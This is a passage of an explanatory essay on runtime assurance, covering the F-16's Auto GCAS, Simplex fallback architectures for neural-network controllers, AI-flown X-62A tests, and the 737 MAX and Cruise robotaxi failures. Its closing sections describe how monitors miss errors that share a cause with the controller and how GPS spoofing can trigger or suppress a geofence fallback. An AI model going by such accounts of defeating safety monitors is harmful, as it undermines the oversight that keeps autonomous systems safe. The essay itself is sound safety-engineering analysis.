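The requirements also list conditions in which Auto GCAS must not act. These include landing, when the jet has to approach the ground, and aerial refueling, when a sudden climb could make it hit the tanker. The system also stays inactive at low speed, because the wings cannot produce enough lift. Their maximum lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so a jet that can just manage 5 g at 400 knots can manage only 1.25 g at 200. Auto GCAS also does not act when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, because pulling harder could make the jet uncontrollable.

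Another requirement keeps the system inactive when equipment it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty inertial navigation unit, which could lead the autopilot to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests check for such faults, and Auto GCAS becomes available again if the fault clears.

When Auto GCAS detects that its data is unreliable, it leaves the primary controller in charge. This is reasonable on the F-16, where the primary controller is usually a conscious, trained pilot. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same rule would leave an unverified network flying without protection just when the sensors had failed.

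### The record since 2014

Sources differ on how many pilots the system has saved, mainly because their counts date from different years. The May 2016 rescue was the fourth. NASA counted eight pilots in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gave 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed rescue in July 2020. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official figure, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

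Lockheed Martin counts one more of each, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The pilots outnumber the aircraft because one of the jets had two people on board. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2, 2026) reports that Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli arm, repeated those numbers as minimums when she announced that Israel was buying the system for its own F-16s.

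Counting a save depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two rescues in 2020, in which Auto GCAS took over about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center credited the system because, by the center's analysis, neither pilot would have recovered in time alone. This is a more careful test than counting every activation as a save.

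Many blackouts never reach that point. The Safety Center recorded eight across the Air Force's aircraft in fiscal year 2020, including those two. All eight pilots were unhurt, and in the other six cases no ground collision system had to intervene. Counting every blackout that ended without injury as a rescue would greatly exaggerate the system's benefit.

In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and more than 14 aircraft over the rest of the F-16's service life. It has already saved more than ten lives.

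A count of saves leaves out the cases in which the system should have acted and didn't, so it can't give a success rate. Flight tests come closer to measuring one. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. The statistics used for failure-free flight hours give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 550 recoveries would fail under the test conditions. But the tests could not show how often a jet in service would be flying too slowly, have the system switched off or lack navigation data when it needed help.

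The figure of 98%, which often appears in writing about Auto GCAS, does not settle the matter because it refers to different things:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. This is a claim about what the system can do, not a rate measured in service.
- Hobbs and colleagues write that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew of its "98% reliability", without defining what counts as a failure.
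- *Popular Science* gives 98% as the share of F-35s in the Air Force and Air National Guard that had the software installed.

Doby gave a lower estimate when the system entered service, predicting that it would eliminate 90% of the F-16's controlled-flight-into-terrain accidents. None of these figures comes from observing what share of would-be crashes the system prevented.

### Crashes it did not prevent

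On April 4, 2018, Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died when his F-16 crashed during practice in Nevada. He had flown upside down for about 22 seconds at roughly 5,500 feet above the ground, then pulled into a descending half-loop. Air Force Times' *Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high-G maneuver* (2018) reports that he reached 8.56 g, was incapacitated for five seconds, and began to recover about a second before impact. Investigators for Air Combat Command concluded that he blacked out, partly because flying upside down had lowered his tolerance for high g. Their findings on the cause do not mention Auto GCAS, so they do not show whether it was working, switched off or absent.

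Any automatic recovery would have had little time to prevent the Thunderbirds crash. The jet hit the ground with its nose 57 degrees down, and Pahrump Valley Times' *Air Force Thunderbirds pilot blacked out before fatal crash in Nevada* quotes the investigators as saying that no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet at that dive angle. At an assumed speed of 400 knots, the jet would have covered the last 2,300 feet in about four seconds, so a recovery would have had to start within about two seconds of the blackout. The routine also called for a steep dive from that height, so a buffer large enough to rescue an unconscious pilot might have interrupted a conscious one flying the routine correctly.

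A crash off Kunsan Air Base in South Korea on December 11, 2023 makes the reason clearer. The Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the crash to the failure of a combined satellite and inertial navigation unit in bad weather. According to Defense News' *Here's what caused an Air Force F-16 jet crash off South Korea* (2024), the pilot's backup attitude indicator was also wrong, and clouds reached down to about 795 feet. He tried to level off at around 3,000 feet but became more disoriented.

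Auto GCAS was built partly to protect pilots who become disoriented in cloud, but its requirements forbid it to act when the navigation system it relies on has failed. The failed unit took away the pilot's main instruments and would also have cut off the data Auto GCAS needs. Staying inactive was probably right, because a recovery based on a false horizon could have steered the jet into the sea. But it means that a single fault could cause both the pilot and the fallback to fail.

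Other crashes lie outside the system's scope. Test pilot Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 in an F-16 that did not have the system. The system also cannot detect collisions between aircraft, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says cause about 24% of F-16 losses.

### What carries over to other machines

Auto GCAS shows that pilots will accept an automatic takeover if it happens late, rarely and in a way they understand. It also shows that a fixed fallback can save lives in regular service without any analysis of the primary controller. But both results came under unusually favorable conditions.

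The hazard is the ground, which doesn't move and which engineers can map before takeoff. This makes collisions easier to prevent, as the attempt to extend the method to other aircraft shows. By 2017, after successful flight tests, the laboratory had a combined system ready for ground and midair collisions. The project then stalled because the jets had no suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions, even though all of them would have been cooperating. Enemy aircraft and civilians walking toward a target would not report their positions.

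Engineers also understand very well how an F-16 responds to a 5 g pull, and they can rehearse the emergency. An alert pilot can deliberately dive at the ground, which reproduces everything relevant to the software, so testers could do it more than a thousand times. Nobody can rehearse a mistaken attack on a bus as faithfully, because the error depends on what the bus looks like, what surrounds it and what the sensors miss.

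Some of the early rescues took place in combat, according to Thuloweit, but none of the rescues described above involved an enemy feeding the jet false positions. Designers of an autonomous weapon would have to expect such interference. The weapon's fallback would become inactive if the weapon detected the false data and followed the F-16's rule, and it could act on a wrong position if the false data went undetected.

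The recovery is also almost harmless to everyone else. An unnecessary climb into empty sky usually takes a few seconds and annoys the pilot, so the designers could set the trigger based on when pilots felt uncomfortable. The F-16 system doesn't show whether weapons have a comparably harmless recovery.

Returning control is easy for similar reasons. Auto GCAS hands the jet back without checking whether the pilot is awake, but it can recover the jet from another dive if the system is still within its operating conditions. As with the pendulum, returning control too early is usually reversible, unlike a missile launch.

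Auto GCAS also never evaluates an attack. It only keeps the jet from hitting the ground, and the requirement not to interfere means it must let pilots attack ground targets. Its record therefore supports using automatic reversion to prevent an armed aircraft from crashing into the ground, whether a person or, as in later tests on a modified F-16, a learned controller is flying. That record provides no evidence about whether software can determine when an attack should stop or when it may safely resume.

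## Does the method work when the primary controller is a learned one?

In the F-16's collision avoidance system, the primary controller is a pilot. Replacing the pilot with a neural network would not change the safety proof, because the decision logic tests each command regardless of how it was produced.

The proof leaves some practical problems open. If a network keeps issuing unsafe commands, the fallback controls the machine most of the time, which keeps it safe but stops it from doing its job. Engineers also retrain networks often, and a network that trains with a fallback always correcting it may never learn to behave safely alone. If the monitor itself relies on a network, for example to find obstacles, engineers have to trust that network too. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in simulation. Learned agents have flown real jets, but under a simpler arrangement.

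### Retraining the network after an unsafe command

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that some early versions of Simplex disabled the primary controller after an unsafe command until someone re-enabled it by hand. This precaution makes sense for a buggy program, which would make the same mistake again, but a neural network can learn from the mistake while the fallback is in charge.

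In Neural Simplex, after the network loses control, it still receives the machine's state and computes commands, but these go to a simulator instead of the machine. The simulator predicts the state each command would have led to one step later. A command that would have taken the machine out of the safe set earns a large penalty, and any other command earns a score for how well it serves the task. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network at every step to raise its score, until the network regains control. Phan and colleagues could have trained the network to copy the fallback's commands instead, but they expected that to reduce performance.

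The design was tested on a simulated rover, a disk 20 centimeters across that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and starts moving again. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 meters per second, the fallback takes over if the network's next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 meters. The network regains control once every obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback.

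The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points and held control for about 16 seconds on average in those runs. These takeovers produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the fallback at several stages of retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
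|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued an unsafe command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong. After retraining, the fallback was needed less often, but it was still necessary because the network issued an unsafe command in 8 of 1,000 runs. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing.

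Their second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. It resembles a weapon more than the rover does, because nobody can take back an excessive dose. Its fallback can only turn off the pump, so the decision logic has to block a dangerous dose before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it failed in all 1,000 test runs on its own. With Neural Simplex running, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The retrained network then completed all 1,000 test runs alone without an unsafe dose. The software could identify a dangerous dose before delivery because equations predict how a dose will change a patient's glucose.

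Phan and colleagues stress that the rule for returning control does not affect safety, because the decision logic still checks every command afterward. That argument would justify returning control automatically in a weapon only if the logic could recognize every wrongful attack.

### Learning to rely on the fallback

Engineers could also protect a network during training by replacing each unsafe command with a safe one and training the network on the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared this with their penalty method on an inverted pendulum, using two reinforcement learning algorithms and training each network for a million steps. They then tested the networks without protection from 1,000 starting positions, ending each run at the first unsafe command.

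Networks trained on the fallback's replacement commands issued an unsafe command in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained on randomly chosen safe commands also failed in every run. Those trained with penalties completed every 500-step run without an unsafe command.

The networks that failed probably did so because they never received a bad score for an unsafe command. Whenever one of them made a mistake in training, the algorithm recorded a good command instead.

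The pendulum is a small task, and the two methods differed in more than the penalty. An unsafe command also ended the training run under the penalty method, but not under the replacement method. The result therefore shows that a network can become completely dependent on its fallback, but not how often this happens or which difference prevented it under the penalty method.

A network's dependence on its fallback is dangerous only when the fallback is unavailable, as it is on the F-16 when the navigation system fails. A network that had always relied on correction would then be flying without it for the first time. Developers can easily check for this dependence by disconnecting the fallback in simulation, as Phan and colleagues did.

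### A fallback that nobody has verified

Neural Simplex still needs a verified fallback, which can be hard to build for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by keeping a checked plan in memory. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) Each cycle has four steps:

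1. The primary controller issues a command.
2. The fallback controller plans a sequence of commands that begins with that command and is meant to end somewhere safe.
3. The decision logic simulates the sequence. If the machine would stay within its limits throughout, and could then repeat the last command forever, the new sequence replaces the one in memory. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

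Engineers must supply one safe sequence at the start. From then on, the memory holds a safe sequence, because only another safe sequence can replace it and carrying out one command leaves the rest of the sequence intact. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense or the simulation runs out of time. The guarantee now depends on the simulation and its model of the machine instead of the fallback.

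This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The primary controller keeps control at every step if it issues only commands from which the machine can recover and if the planner and decision logic are both ideal.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew toward the opposite side, which would bring them together in the middle. The neural networks were in the fallback, and the primary controller was an ordinary autopilot that steered each jet toward its destination. The networks were compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that was designed with two aircraft in mind, but the researchers ran them on larger groups. They set the minimum separation at 1,500 feet.

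| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but pushed the jets much further off course than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the checked system sent the jets around in something like a traffic roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed. The experiment is only indirect evidence about learned primary controllers, but it shows that a flawed network can serve as the fallback if software checks each of its plans before using it.

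The margin in the 15-aircraft case was six inches. That is enough in a simulation with exact positions for every jet, but errors in real position readings could easily exceed it. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in a separate simulation of seven robots, where computing the reachable sets took about two milliseconds. They did not do so for the 15 jets, which together have 240 state variables.

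Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The jets needed almost a minute just to reach the middle of the circle. Faster code or more processors would help, but Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that the method is a poor fit for a system whose checks often run out of time. Their extended version blends the two controllers' commands within a group, which reduces the loss of performance when the fallback has to intervene.

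Earlier work checked the fallback's path during operation in simulation, and Singletary and colleagues have since flown a blending system that does this on a real jet, the X-62. Its primary controller was a human pilot, however, rather than a learned one.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The same aircraft had already flown under learned control. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, in which AI agents flew the jet against simulated opponents. The agents came from the laboratory and from a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but notes that the flights differed in some ways from the simulations and that the weapons were also simulated.

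In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16 for the first time, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that developed some of the algorithms. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

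It is unclear whether those 21 flights include the dogfights. Kohler, who writes for the Air Force's test wing, gives 21 as the total. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents flew 21 missions before the dogfights began, which would make the total higher.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, and Ryan Hefron, who managed the program at DARPA, told Air & Space Forces Magazine the same about the earlier flights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights without a takeover can't rule out a takeover rate as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

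A safety pilot would also have had little time to prevent a collision. If the two jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, as the nose-to-nose encounters suggest, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second.

Besides the pilots, the aircraft has a protective system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the team left it unchanged when it installed the agents. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He said that no test carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

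The safety trips are a form of runtime assurance with latched reversion, because the agent does not regain control as soon as the jet is steady. But The Air Current's description does not establish that the X-62A had a full Simplex system with a verified fallback. The automatic part only has to steady the jet before a test pilot takes over. Limits on the jet's own motion also would not be enough to keep it away from another aircraft.

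The pilots' record therefore does not show that the agents always stayed within limits. Kohler was referring to the switch that the pilots could operate, and did not say how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. People also had to notice and add some missing limits. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the team added them before the live flights.

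An AFRL official credited the safety trips with speeding up the work. The team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without safety or airworthiness problems. Hobbs and colleagues claim this practical advantage for leaving the primary controller unverified.

### Flights since the dogfights

The X-62A's autonomous combat maneuvers continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. By 2026 the agents were using live sensor data. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in April they flew 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, guided by a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat.

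Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says that in a second set of X-62A tests that month, the team tested improved safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set operating limits. The team also installed an agent from an outside developer, which is a realistic test of the principle that the protection should work whoever wrote the primary controller.

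The Air Force has also modified several other F-16s so that learned agents can fly them, under a program called VENOM. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the jets began flying in June and that an agent first took control about a month later, while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. According to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), the program is meant to speed up software testing for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a planned family of uncrewed jets.

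An uncrewed jet could not use the X-62A's arrangement as it stands, because the safety trips only need to keep the aircraft steady until the pilot on board takes over. Without a pilot on board, the automatic fallback would have to keep flying the jet, perhaps for a long time, until it landed or someone took control remotely.

### When the monitor has to recognize things

A machine has to perceive the objects around it to avoid them, and engineers increasingly use neural networks for this. If the network that steers a car also supplies the monitor with obstacle positions, a single mistake can cause both the steering and the monitor to fail.

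*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which gives the monitor its own obstacle detector. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a simple geometric method that engineers can analyze. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the fallback controller brakes the car.

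Because the detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, the car sometimes brakes for one it would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper co-written by Lui Sha, lets the monitor use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The car still brakes for obstacles in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for those in the next one.

Designers normally don't let a monitor use a network's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can do so without losing the guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that neither the output nor the network's obstacle detection feeds into the other. They rule out using anything the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and its monitor.

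The guarantee does not cover a failure of lane and obstacle detection together, and in that case the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault disrupts the car's planning, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the monitor. When both detectors fail, the probability that the planning fails is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor
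- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex

If all three probabilities were 50%, these would come to 75%, 50% and 62.5%.

How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together. In the car that Bansal and colleagues simulated, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and lidar. Neither output fed into the other, but glare or smoke could still spoil both, so their faults may not be independent.

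Bansal and colleagues made the network miss obstacles by replaying commands from an empty road, with ten runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and stopped every time with either monitored design, Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed with any design, but it finished its route in one run with Perception Simplex, compared with seven with Synergistic Simplex.

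They also tested communication in the other direction, in a separate simulator. The monitor sent the missed obstacle's location to the car's planner, which could then try to produce a safe plan before the fallback braked. The car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

These results assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, though the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. The detector establishes that something is there but does not identify it. This is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting any solid object, but not for a weapon that has to identify its target.

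Zheng and colleagues extend the approach to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and many newer robots. They propose that such a model translate its sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, with an uncertainty estimate for each. A monitor can then check rules about those objects, which it could not do with the network's internal numbers. As uncertainty grows, the monitor could tighten the machine's limits, then block individual actions, and finally switch to a verified fallback.

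They propose a research agenda and do not test a finished system. They acknowledge that engineers would have to set some of the monitor's thresholds from test results, which do not provide a formal guarantee. The list of objects can also be wrong. If the model leaves a pedestrian off it, the machine can hit the pedestrian despite correct reasoning at every later step. Similarly, if the drone over the refinery had a verified rule that it may attack only missile launchers, the rule would still permit an attack on a bus that the network had labeled as a launcher.

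## What must be trusted, and how have automatic fallbacks failed?

The safety proof for a Simplex system lets engineers ignore how the primary controller works, but it depends on five assumptions. The model must predict how the machine moves, and the sensors must measure its state correctly. The monitor must detect danger in time, the fallback must work when it takes over, and the safety limit must cover the harm people want to avoid. If any of these assumptions fails, the machine can still kill someone, even if the proof is correct.

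### What the proof assumes

Real machines rarely behave exactly like their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the difference is significant. If rain halved the tires' grip, the monitor for the car approaching a wall would still use a calculation that is correct only for a dry road. It would allow 4 meters per second at 8 meters from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 2.8 meters per second.

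The model also has to cover anything else that moves. The software on Musau and colleagues' racing car predicted the paths of other cars by assuming that they would briefly keep the same speed and direction. That assumption is reasonable for a second on a racetrack, but less reasonable for a person who has just heard an explosion and may suddenly run or turn.

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so designers must decide which error is worse. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16, whose designers tolerate very few false alarms, with an elevator door, which can reopen unnecessarily with little harm but must not close on a person.

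The fallback usually depends on the same motors, control surfaces and power supply as the primary controller. A drone that is sinking because a motor has failed may be unable to make the climb its fallback commands, even if engineers thoroughly verified that climb for a drone with all its motors running.

The safety limit can be wrong even when everything else works. An elevator that never exceeds its speed limit is still dangerous if its doors open between floors, so designers need a separate rule to prevent that. They cannot tell from the mathematics that such a rule is missing. Hobbs and colleagues quote K. Y. Rozier, who considers specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

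### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both times, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

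The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations and drew on the preliminary Indonesian and Ethiopian reports. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says that the Lion Air jet's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right one throughout the flight. The Ethiopian jet's left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's reading and far beyond any angle at which an airliner normally flies.

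Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on their control wheels. But MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later if the angle still appeared too high, as it always did with a broken sensor. The Lion Air crew fought more than 20 of these movements in about six minutes and did not fully counter the last few.

A different crew had flown the same Lion Air jet on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the jet still tended to pitch down and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data indicate that the motor was connected again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then moved the stabilizer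 once more, and the jet began to pitch down.

The software wrongly assumed that the sensors reported the machine's real state. Simple checks would have caught the fault. Hobbs and colleagues describe "reasonableness checks", which reject readings outside a plausible range and could have caught the Ethiopian reading. An error of 20 degrees might pass such a check, but comparing the two sensors would have revealed it. With only two sensors, the software could not have known which was right, but it could have left the stabilizer alone.

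In its review of the airplane, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2022), which regulates US aviation, lists safety issues that include MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and its authority over the stabilizer. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also identifies MCAS's vulnerability to the failure of a single sensor.

Boeing added MCAS to improve the jet's handling. It was not a verified Simplex system, and it did not check whether the pilots could still recover after its next command. In effect, the pilots were the fallback, and Boeing had not tested them under the fault that would require them to step in. According to the NTSB, Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that caused the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other warnings that the failure would have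 set off, including a violently shaking control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It had assumed that pilots would easily recognize the problem and correct it immediately. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews in the two accidents did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. A human fallback needs testing under the same faults as an automatic one, and needs it just as much.

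### The Cruise robotaxi: the wrong kind of stop

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired to find the cause. The car software's response to a collision depended on the type of impact. A frontal collision like this one should have triggered an emergency stop. After a less severe side collision, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane before stopping.

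The software used the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and concluded that this was a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

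| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet farther on |

The monitor misidentified the crash, and the fallback then responded as designed for a different kind of crash. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

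A much simpler check finally stopped the car from dragging her. Her body was resisting the car's movement, so one wheel had turned a different amount from the others. The software stopped the car because of this mismatch, without identifying its cause. Koopman (2024) writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Stopping at the curb protects the car and other traffic from a second collision but does not help someone trapped under the car, so the safety limit had also left out the harm that mattered most.

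He argues that the car, which waited a twentieth of a second before moving, should at least have needed remote staff to override the stop. This would have been a latched stop that only a human could release, and it could have worked even though the software had misjudged the crash. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

The Cruise car was not a verified Simplex system either, because no separate, verified controller took over. The driving software that had lost track of the pedestrian also supplied the tracks used to choose the response. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023.

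### Why the monitor needs to fail separately

If a primary controller errs in 1% of cases and its monitor misses 1% of those errors, an error goes undetected in one case in 10,000. But if the two share sensors, the bad data that causes an error may also cause the monitor to miss it. If the monitor misses half of the controller's errors, that rises to one case in 200, 50 times as many.

Testing the monitor alone might not reveal whether it fails in the same cases as the controller. If each gets 100 of 10,000 test cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about one case. If the same fog or glare causes many of both systems' errors, both might be wrong in 50. The monitor is 99% accurate either way, so engineers need to test it specifically on cases that the controller gets wrong.

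Let s be the share of the controller's errors whose cause also blinds the monitor, and let m be the share of the remaining errors that the monitor misses. With a controller that errs 1% of the time, the share of cases that get through is

0.01 × [s + (1 − s)m]

The table shows the effect of making the monitor ten times as reliable on the errors that have no shared cause.

| Errors with a shared cause (s) | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
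|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Even when only 5% of errors have a shared cause, a better monitor makes little difference. Engineers would gain more by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor.

The same fault can also affect both a machine and the person operating it. According to the NTSB's account, the bad sensor reading that activated MCAS on the 737 MAX caused the dangerous movement and also set off several cockpit warnings, which made the problem harder for the crew to diagnose. The F-16 crash off Kunsan followed a similar pattern.

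If the monitor for the drone over the refinery examines the same smoky video as the network, it would probably miss many of the network's mistakes. A person watching that video from a distant control room might do little better. The operator adds independent protection only if they have other information, such as a report from someone near the target.

### When two fallbacks disagree

An aircraft may need separate fallbacks to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Each can be verified on its own and still be unsafe in combination with the others, because the proofs may rely on different maneuvers. For example, if a car has a wall ahead and a truck closing in behind, braking would avoid the wall and accelerating would avoid the truck. The car is therefore inside the safe set for each hazard, but no single command avoids both.

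Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, a virtual boundary around the area where it may fly, and they describe two remedies.

One option is to build an integrated system that accounts for all the limits together. The midair collision system developed for fighters, for example, chooses among nine maneuvers, and a version that also takes the ground into account rules out any that would end in a crash. An integrated system could also move the geofence's trigger inward, leaving room to avoid the ground without crossing the boundary. Such a system finds better maneuvers than separate systems would, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

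The alternative is to keep a separate monitor and fallback for each hazard and respond to the most critical one first, as a pilot would. NASA researchers and colleagues used this approach in the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture. Engineers can verify each part separately and add new ones easily. But the aircraft may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground, and Hobbs and colleagues say that whether this is acceptable depends on the scenario. Crossing it for a few seconds may not matter over an empty field but could in the path of landing airliners.

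The ranking also has to cover every combination of hazards. Two or more monitors can activate at once in four ways if there are three monitors, and in 57 ways if there are six. A fixed ranking always produces an answer, but engineers have to check whether that answer is safe for each combination. An armed drone would raise harder conflicts, because a limit on where it may fly could conflict with a limit on where it may let a weapon fall.

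### An enemy who controls the sensors

Sensor faults usually happen by chance, but an enemy can choose when and how a sensor goes wrong. Satellite navigation is an obvious target because a transmitter can imitate the satellites' signals and make a drone calculate a false position, an attack called spoofing.

A spoofer could exploit an automatic fallback in two opposite ways. A false position that makes the drone appear about to cross its geofence will trigger the fallback unnecessarily, stopping the drone's attack. A false position safely inside the geofence will prevent the fallback from triggering when the drone is really crossing. Making the monitor more cautious makes the first kind of spoofing easier, while making it less cautious makes the second easier.

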